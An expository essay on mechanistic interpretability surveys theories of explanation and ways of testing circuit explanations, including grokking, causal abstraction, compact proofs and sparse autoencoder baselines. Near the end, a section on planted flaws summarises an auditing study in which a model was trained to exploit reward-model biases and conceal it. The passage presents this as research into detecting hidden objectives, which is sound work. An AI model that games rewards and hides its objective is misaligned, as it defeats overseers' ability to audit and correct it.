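*Mechanists* say that understanding a behaviour means knowing which parts produce it, what each part does, and how they are organised. In the circuit, the parts are a channel that is active at opening brackets, an attention layer that averages the channel's activity, and a second attention layer that compares the average with a threshold to decide between one closing bracket and two. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza describes finding such mechanisms by dividing a task into smaller ones,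 locating the parts that perform them, and reassembling the whole. His example is a group of neurons that detect curves in an image network. Researchers at OpenAI traced how early layers detect simple stripes and later layers combine them into lines and then curves. They then built a working curve detector from scratch using the same design.

A mechanist would want an account like this for everything important that a language model does. The account might need several levels, because people can also ask how each part works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single level is the correct one for dividing up a network, just as biologists can study organs, cells or molecules. An engineer who has to repair a model would welcome an account of its mechanism, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her would probably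 find it useless.

On the *interventionist* account, associated with the philosopher James Woodward, explaining an outcome means showing how it would change if something it depends on were different. "An unmatched bracket in a comment makes the model close the list twice" is an explanation in this sense, even to someone who has never seen the circuit behind the behavior. The relationship has to hold over some range of changes, but the explanation doesn't require knowing every step between cause and effect.

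Scientific understanding of a language model would require reliable answers about what happens when people change the prompt, a feature or the training data, and some idea of when those answers stop being reliable. This kind of understanding is useful to people who want to control a model or contest its decisions, as Glenn Rodríguez did with his parole score. It is less useful to people worried about a change nobody has thought to ask about.

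Henk de Regt's account is more pragmatic. As Beisbart reports it, people understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the data and is consistent. A theory is intelligible to people who can draw conclusions from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that the circuit takes an average can see that a long passage will dilute the count, while someone who has only the weights would have to run the model to find out.

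To meet this standard, researchers would need a theory of a language model that they could reason with in their heads. Anyone who has to judge how a model would behave in a situation too dangerous to test needs such a theory. The philosopher Alison Hills lists abilities an examiner could check, such as restating an explanation in one's own words and working out what would follow if the facts were slightly different. Thompson cautions that a theory may be unintelligible to one generation of scientists and clear to the next, and that people can be very good at using a wrong theory.

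A further view is that good explanations can be *strictly false*. The usual formula for how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth,

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

where $L$ is the pendulum's length and $g$ the strength of gravity, assumes that the swing is vanishingly small. When a pendulum swings 10° to each side, it really takes 0.2 per cent longer than the formula says, and at 90° it takes 18 per cent longer. But the formula correctly shows that length matters and the weight of the bob doesn't.

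The description of the bracket circuit is idealised in the same way. It treats attention as perfectly even and leaves out some components, yet it predicted the model's mistakes. An idealised account of a language model would be enough for a developer who wants to know the main cause of some behaviour, provided that researchers also found out where the account fails, but not for someone who has to guarantee that the model will never deceive its users.

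### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want interpretability researchers to aim for more than useful falsehoods. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- *Model-level*: the explanation concerns the network itself, and not the surrounding software that picks words or runs tools.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that are really there, and not to convenient fictions.
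- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation, a general law or a statement of what something is for doesn't qualify.
- *Falsifiable*: they don't define this, but it usually means that an experiment could prove the explanation wrong.

These conditions make sense only if the network contains an explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, because the world has regularities, so the training data do too, and a network that predicts new cases well must have captured some of them. They therefore regard the network's own computation as an explanation of its output, and researchers have to extract that explanation.

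An extracted explanation is faithful, in their sense, if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activity at each layer. Matching the outputs isn't enough. Suppose somebody said the clock network adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is too large. This explanation would give the right answer every time, but it would be unfaithful because the network works with angles.

This standard alone would be too easy to meet, because an exact copy of the network would match the original at every layer without explaining anything. An explanation also has to be shorter than the network and use concepts that people can grasp. Such an explanation may not exist, for instance if the network has memorised some answers or relies on many unrelated rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that it does exist *Explanatory Optimism*. The weak form holds that people could understand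 most of the important behaviour of an intelligence like a neural network, and the strong form holds that they could understand all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form, and they acknowledge that models may use "alien concepts" that nobody can translate.

They say the field couldn't succeed if even the weak version were false. That seems right for a complete explanation of a model, but less so for the partial explanations most researchers now seek. A steering vector can be useful even if most of the network remains incomprehensible.

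Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the internal explanation is unique, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Williams and colleagues that no single way of dividing a network into parts is the true one. The practical difference may be small, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on the concepts that person already has, the precision they need, and how they want to use the explanation.

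### A chip that people already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor whose workings engineers already knew. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had mapped all 3,510 of its transistors from microscope photographs of the silicon. With a simulator based on this map, Jonas and Kording could read the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. They ran three games on it, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as the chip's behaviours.

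In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording first disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip that ran three video games, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only some of the games. A careless researcher might have concluded that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game.

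Jonas and Kording next compared each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors tracked brightness closely, although their function was not directly related to it. Averaging the activity in each region of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these revealed little about what the chip was doing. Finally, they reduced the whole chip's activity to a few common patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the researchers could recognise these only because they already knew the chip had those signals.

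An engineer would instead explain that groups of the chip's transistors form logic gates, and that gates form adders and registers, which are small stores for numbers. These carry out simple instructions, and a game is a long list of instructions. A transistor that matters only for Donkey Kong probably belongs to a part that the other two games happen not to need. None of the methods revealed this organisation, and better recordings wouldn't have helped, because the researchers already had a complete record.

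Engineers understand such a machine, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding it is impossible. Nor does it rule out better methods, such as guessing what a group of transistors does and testing the guess. But people who study language models also switch off parts and look for activity that tracks some property of the input, and they have no blueprint to check their interpretations against.

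### From observations to mechanisms

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, think that the field lacks agreed rules for reasoning from such results to a mechanism. They propose six principles, which would have helped with the chip:

1. Ask how far a finding depends on the way of measuring it.
2. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. The single transistor was probably the wrong unit for explaining a game.
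3. Check that the system uses the information a part carries. A transistor can track brightness without anything else in the chip relying on it for that.
4. Don't confuse mattering with having a particular job. The "Donkey Kong transistor" matters to the game, but this doesn't reveal what it does.
5. Work out how the jobs depend on one another.
6. Find out what stays the same when conditions change, for example when training starts from different random parameters, and then reconsider the choice of unit.

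Neuroscientists have found that disabling a brain region can give a misleading picture of what it does. Briefly silencing a certain region in a zebra finch immediately impairs the bird's song, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers. The brief silencing also disrupts other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. Experiments on language models can mislead in the opposite direction, since removing a part may have little effect when other parts compensate for it.

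An experiment on mice shows how researchers can go from knowing what each part of a system does to knowing how the parts are organised. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the time the mouse was due to move. The researchers needed both results to conclude that each side can apparently maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other.

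The principles are sensible, but they don't specify how much evidence each step needs, so researchers could follow all of them and still disagree about whether they had found a mechanism. Hu and colleagues partly agree with Sullivan about using models to study the world. They say a mechanism discovered inside a model is only a hypothesis about the phenomenon being studied until independent evidence supports it.

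### A theory of learning

Another approach is to look for laws of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is starting to emerge and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". It would be to interpretability what physics is to biology, making numerical predictions about averages and totals while ignoring most of the detail.

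One of the regularities they cite concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply it curves upwards as the parameters move away from a low point. Suppose there is one parameter, at a distance $w$ from its best value, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$, where $k$ is the sharpness. If $\eta$ is the step size that the developer has chosen, each training step changes the distance to

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta k)\,w$$

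With a step size of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.5, so the parameter overshoots but gets closer. If the sharpness is 25, every step multiplies the distance by −1.5, and the parameter moves further away. The boundary is at $k = 2/\eta$, which is 20 here. Real networks have many parameters and more complicated losses, but when developers train them on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness often climbs to about $2/\eta$ and hovers there. Someone who knows only the step size can therefore predict the sharpness without knowing what the network has learned.

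Simon and colleagues also point to scaling laws, to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and to extreme cases such as networks with infinitely wide layers. Other evidence comes from methods for separating the effects of different training settings, and from patterns that recur across very different networks. They admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice and that developers found most training methods by trial and error, but they note that steam engines also came before thermodynamics.

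A mature theory of this kind would come close to de Regt's standard for the learning procedure, because developers could foresee the effects of their choices without training a model each time. An auditor couldn't use it to determine whether a particular model is lying, just as a physicist can't use the gas laws to locate a particular molecule. It could still help the auditor indirectly, by predicting what sort of structure to look for. The calculation for two features sharing one neuron already does this on a small scale by predicting how rare the features must be before sharing is worthwhile.

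## How explanations of a model's internals are tested, and how they fare

Researchers can test an explanation most thoroughly on a network small enough to run on every possible input. The standard example is the network that does clock arithmetic with waves, which has one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. At first the network only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through them it suddenly became almost perfectly accurate on the rest as well.

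### The explanation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency 14, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round 14 times, so each step of 1 is a turn of 14 × 360° ÷ 113, or about 44.6°. Adding 70 and 60 on this circle takes three steps:

1. The network places 70 at 242° and 60 at 156°, storing each angle as a cosine and a sine.
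2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total, 398°, which is the same direction as 38°.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The correct answer, 17, is also at 38°, so it scores cos 0° = 1.

One circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. On this circle 25 is only 3° away from 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up the scores. For the sum $a + b$, its score for an answer $c$ is roughly

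$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}} \cos\left(360° \times \frac{k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weights, but 17 still wins easily.

### Predicting what the network does

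The wave explanation predicts the right answer for every pair, but so does the explanation that the network adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is too large. To tell the two apart, researchers can test them against the scores the network gives all 113 possible answers for each pair, about 1.4 million scores in total. The wave formula, with one fitted weight per frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in these scores. The add-and-subtract explanation gives no reason why one wrong answer should score higher than another. The wave formula's fit is unlikely to be luck, because the researchers had only five weights to adjust and 56 frequencies to choose from.

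The explanation also accounted for how the network's training progressed. At each stage, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies left in its output, and with only those frequencies removed. The frequencies contributed nothing for the first 1,400 passes. Their contribution then grew steadily until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The sudden improvement came when training removed the memorised answers. The early stage is a useful control because the analysis doesn't find the wave algorithm when the network is only memorising.

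An explanation can closely fit a network's outputs and still describe the wrong mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different method for the same task. One alternative, called the "pizza" algorithm, takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint's direction gives half the sum of their angles, and the network then doubles it. If the two positions are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak.

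*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a pizza network that adds modulo 59. The pizza formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores and the formula for adding angles accounted for 98 per cent, so anyone judging by the outputs would have picked the wrong algorithm. The network also produced weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which compensated for the pizza method's weaknesses. When the researchers isolated the part of the calculation that performs the pizza method, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation, against 85 per cent for the angle formula.

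### Removing and swapping parts

Looking at outputs wasn't enough to identify the pizza network's method, so researchers also switch off parts of a network, or replace their activity with what a different input produces. Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of the modulo-113 network by setting them to zero. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the others together cut the loss by 70 per cent. The researchers then tested the neurons, one step earlier in the network. The activity of 512 neurons can vary in 512 independent directions, but the explanation needs only ten of them, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer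 the same probability.

Swapping a model's internal activity between inputs can show which parts carry the information that decides an answer. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain and replaced one module's activity with its activity from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The classifier then answered "vacuum cleaner". Replacing the activity of any one of the first three modules of this type had the same effect, so each of them can determine the answer, but the test doesn't show what any of them computes.

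### Replacing the network with the explanation

If an explanation is right, researchers should be able to substitute it for the part of the network it describes. Nanda and colleagues found that simple wave formulas described 433 of a network's 512 neurons well. When they replaced those neurons' activity with the formulas' values, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change. The loss fell by 77 per cent when they kept only the parts of the formulas that represent the sum of the two input numbers.

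That improvement is good evidence that the network's correct answers come from the waves. It also means that the formula doesn't describe the network exactly, because an exact copy would have had the same loss. The formula leaves out small errors that the network makes.

A larger gap concerns how the neurons produce these waves. Combining two angles requires multiplying cosines and sines, but a neuron only computes a weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero. As Yip and colleagues point out, the original explanation described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, and left the layer itself as a black box. They filled this gap for pizza networks. If $\theta$ is the total angle and $\gamma$ is the angle of a possible answer, then

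$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0,\ \cos\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2} + \varphi\right)\right) \cos(\gamma + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta - \gamma)$$

The left side is the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, at its own value of $\varphi$, and the rectangles add up to roughly the whole area. The right side is largest when the answer's angle equals the total. So the layer can score answers correctly even though no neuron multiplies two inputs.

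### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Swapping experiments need a rule for deciding whether the network matched the explanation. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern supplied one in 2019, with a formal definition of causal abstraction. In simplified form, let $N_i(x)$ be the state of the network on input $x$ after an intervention $i$, such as a swap. Let $\tau$ translate the network's state into the variables of a simpler algorithm $A$, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

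$$\tau(N_i(x)) = A_{\omega(i)}(x)$$

for every input and every permitted intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm has one internal variable, the sum. Given 70 and 60, the sum is 130, but if someone changes it to 50, the sum of 20 and 30, the algorithm answers 50. The matching experiment runs the network on 70 and 60 but replaces its activity in the ten wave directions with the activity from 20 and 30. If the explanation is right, the network should also answer 50. Researchers repeat this with many pairs and report the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, called interchange intervention accuracy. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used this approach on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and found that a simple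 algorithm matched it well on one task, judging whether a price lies between two limits.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether the details that are irrelevant under an explanation really are irrelevant. Researchers replace each part's activity with its activity on a random input that, under the explanation, should make no difference, and see whether the network still works. In the modulo-113 network, the last step should depend only on the sum. When the input is 70 and 60, the activity for frequency 14 could come from 10 and 7, and the activity for frequency 35 from 100 and 30, since all three pairs sum to 17 modulo 113. Activity outside the ten wave directions could come from any pair.

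A useless explanation can pass this test. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters everywhere in the network allows no swaps, so the network works exactly as before. A good scrubbing score therefore means little unless the explanation is also much simpler than the network.

### Proving a bound on accuracy

Compact proofs measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. Running the modulo-113 network on all 12,769 pairs would prove exactly how accurate the network is, but doing so requires no understanding of how it works. An explanation should allow a shorter proof by showing that many cases work in the same way. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst case. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, or a proven minimum closer to the true accuracy.

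In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks had a single attention layer and no layer of neurons. They give larger numbers more attention and copy the number that gets the most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so when the input is 12, 10, 7 and 3, the 12 gets about 92 per cent of the attention.

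The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof. The table shows three of them, with averages over the networks.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Proven minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to group cases further | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because, if a network this simple is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on related inputs with four. The proof takes about four million times less calculation than running the network on every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The bound from the shortest proof in the table is much lower still, because the explanation is only approximately true. The bounds also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the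 explanation better, even when the proofs were equally long.

The method's main difficulty is noise. Gross and colleagues approximated each of three tables of parameters by its main pattern, which left a small error in each. These errors mostly don't reinforce one another in the real network, but the researchers had no short proof of that. They had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. That would be a serious problem for models with many layers, and they suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens.

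Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. Checking their rectangles takes time proportional to the size of the network rather than to the number of possible inputs. They proved that the rectangles' error is at most 48 to 70 per cent of the typical area, depending on the frequency, but the actual error is 3 to 5 per cent. The bound still shows that the explanation captures something, but it covers only the layer of neurons and doesn't bound the network's accuracy.

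Proofs have also helped researchers choose between rival explanations. Addition on a clock face is a simple case of combining symmetries. Researchers had published conflicting accounts of how small networks combine more complicated ones, such as rearrangements of four or five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs of the networks' minimum accuracy, and the new explanation gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for any step-by-step causal explanation. So far, these successes all involve tiny networks.

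### Several explanations of one network

Contradictory explanations might pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or detecting "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately.

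The researchers tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. They could read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in an average of 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activity, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each in the network. Both algorithms reached perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 different arrangements altogether.

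The problem was worse in larger networks. Increasing the layers from two neurons each to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement, because adding an idle neuron to a working circuit can produce one that counts as new. But it is a real problem when two different algorithms pass the same causal test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve it, since a competing explanation may need only one more neuron. They also consider the reply that an explanation only has to be useful for prediction and control. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe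 different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

That reply is reasonable when the rival explanations make the same predictions about everything people care about, but the pizza and angle-adding explanations don't. Without its extra waves, a pizza network would do poorly on numbers on opposite sides of the circle, while a network that adds angles would not. Researchers can look for cases like this, where rival explanations predict different mistakes.

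### Translations that do the work themselves

How strict the test is depends on how freely researchers may choose the translation $\tau$. They usually require it to be linear, so that each variable of the algorithm corresponds to certain directions in the network's activity, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the linearity requirement, almost any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The add-and-subtract explanation of the modulo-113 network would then pass as easily as the wave explanation.

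The proof assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that for every possible output, each layer has a state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated translation can then identify the input from the layer's activity, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and choose a state that makes the network produce that output. Because the translation carries out the algorithm, the network only has to preserve the information.

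This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, and the models had to name the recipient. A flexible translation matched an algorithm for this task to the models with perfect interchange accuracy, even when the models' parameters were random and they couldn't do the task. But a translation failed on names that weren't in its training data, so testing on new material catches at least some false matches. Linear translations did well only as the model learned the task, which suggests that they reveal more about the model, though the researchers couldn't justify that formally.

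Philosophers have a similar puzzle about whether almost any physical object could count as running any program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that people had presumed stricter causal requirements would rule this out, and the theorem makes that harder to maintain. Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that they can link causally unrelated features so that together the features imitate a variable the researchers were looking for.

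Researchers can miss a real algorithm if they consider too few ways of describing a network's internals. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to need waves of every frequency, which suggested a much less readable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to researchers' use of waves suited to addition. Writing each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base turns multiplication into addition of the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 gives 12, which leaves 5, as does 3⁵. When researchers described the network in terms of these exponents, they found that it used only a few frequencies, as in addition, and could read its algorithm.

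The wave explanation of the modulo-113 network is more convincing than most, partly because the researchers had little freedom to adjust it to pass the test. They used fixed formulas for the waves and read the ten directions off the network's parameters, instead of training a translation to make the test succeed.

### Comparing with random features

Sparse autoencoders give researchers far more freedom because they produce tens of thousands of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested them on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth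 found 43 per cent.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones on Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. In one version, they set each feature's direction at random and kept it fixed. In another, they did the same with the patterns each feature responds to. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training but had to stay fairly close to their random starting points. The table compares the trained autoencoders' scores with those of the random baselines that came closest, which were mostly soft-frozen.

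| Test | Trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a feature's description when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as sentiment, with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might involve making the model place Paris in Japan while still treating its people as French speakers.

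The soft-frozen version was only partly random. Its directions could turn by up to 37° from where they started, which leaves plenty of room for learning, and training also decided when each feature became active. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions did worse, reproducing only 58 per cent of the activity and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. But they detected concepts as well as trained ones in at least one comparison, probably because some of 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

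Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. A high score now needs to be compared with a random baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds the opposite check, an artificial autoencoder that contains the true features exactly. A sound test should rank it far above scrambled autoencoders.

### Finding a planted flaw

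All of these tests can miss something rare. Suppose somebody had trained the modulo-113 network to answer 18 instead of 17 for 70 and 60, and correctly for everything else. The wave formula would still account for about 95 per cent of the variation in its scores, and its accuracy would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points. Even a proof of 95 per cent accuracy would allow 638 wrong pairs. To test directly whether researchers would notice such a flaw, someone can plant one and ask them to find it.

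In the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it.

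Teams with internal access clearly had an advantage, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from looking inside the model. In the later experiment with natural language autoencoders, AI agents did well with either kind of access alone. Looking inside may therefore help most when outsiders have no access to the data, or when the data don't reveal the cause. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know.

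For each test, the table lists the largest system that passed it among the studies discussed here. Passing means that at least one explanation did well on at least one task, not that researchers explained the whole model.

| Test | What it rules out | Largest system |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new behaviour from a mechanism | Explanations that fit only known cases | OpenAI's small sparse model, on closing brackets |
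| Removing or swapping parts | Parts that merely track the answer without affecting it | Claude 3.5 Haiku, for single answers |
| Replacing parts with formulas | Explanations that leave out something the task needs | Modulo-113 network, for 433 of 512 neurons |
| Interchange accuracy with a linear translation | Algorithms whose variables don't affect the output as predicted | Alpaca (7 billion parameters), on one task |
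| Causal scrubbing | Explanations that wrongly treat something as irrelevant | Two-layer language model, in part |
| Compact proof of accuracy | Explanations too vague or inaccurate to shorten the proof | One-layer networks that pick the largest number |
| Comparison with a random baseline | Scores that need no real features | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), on some measures only |
| Finding a planted flaw | Methods that miss a known problem | A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
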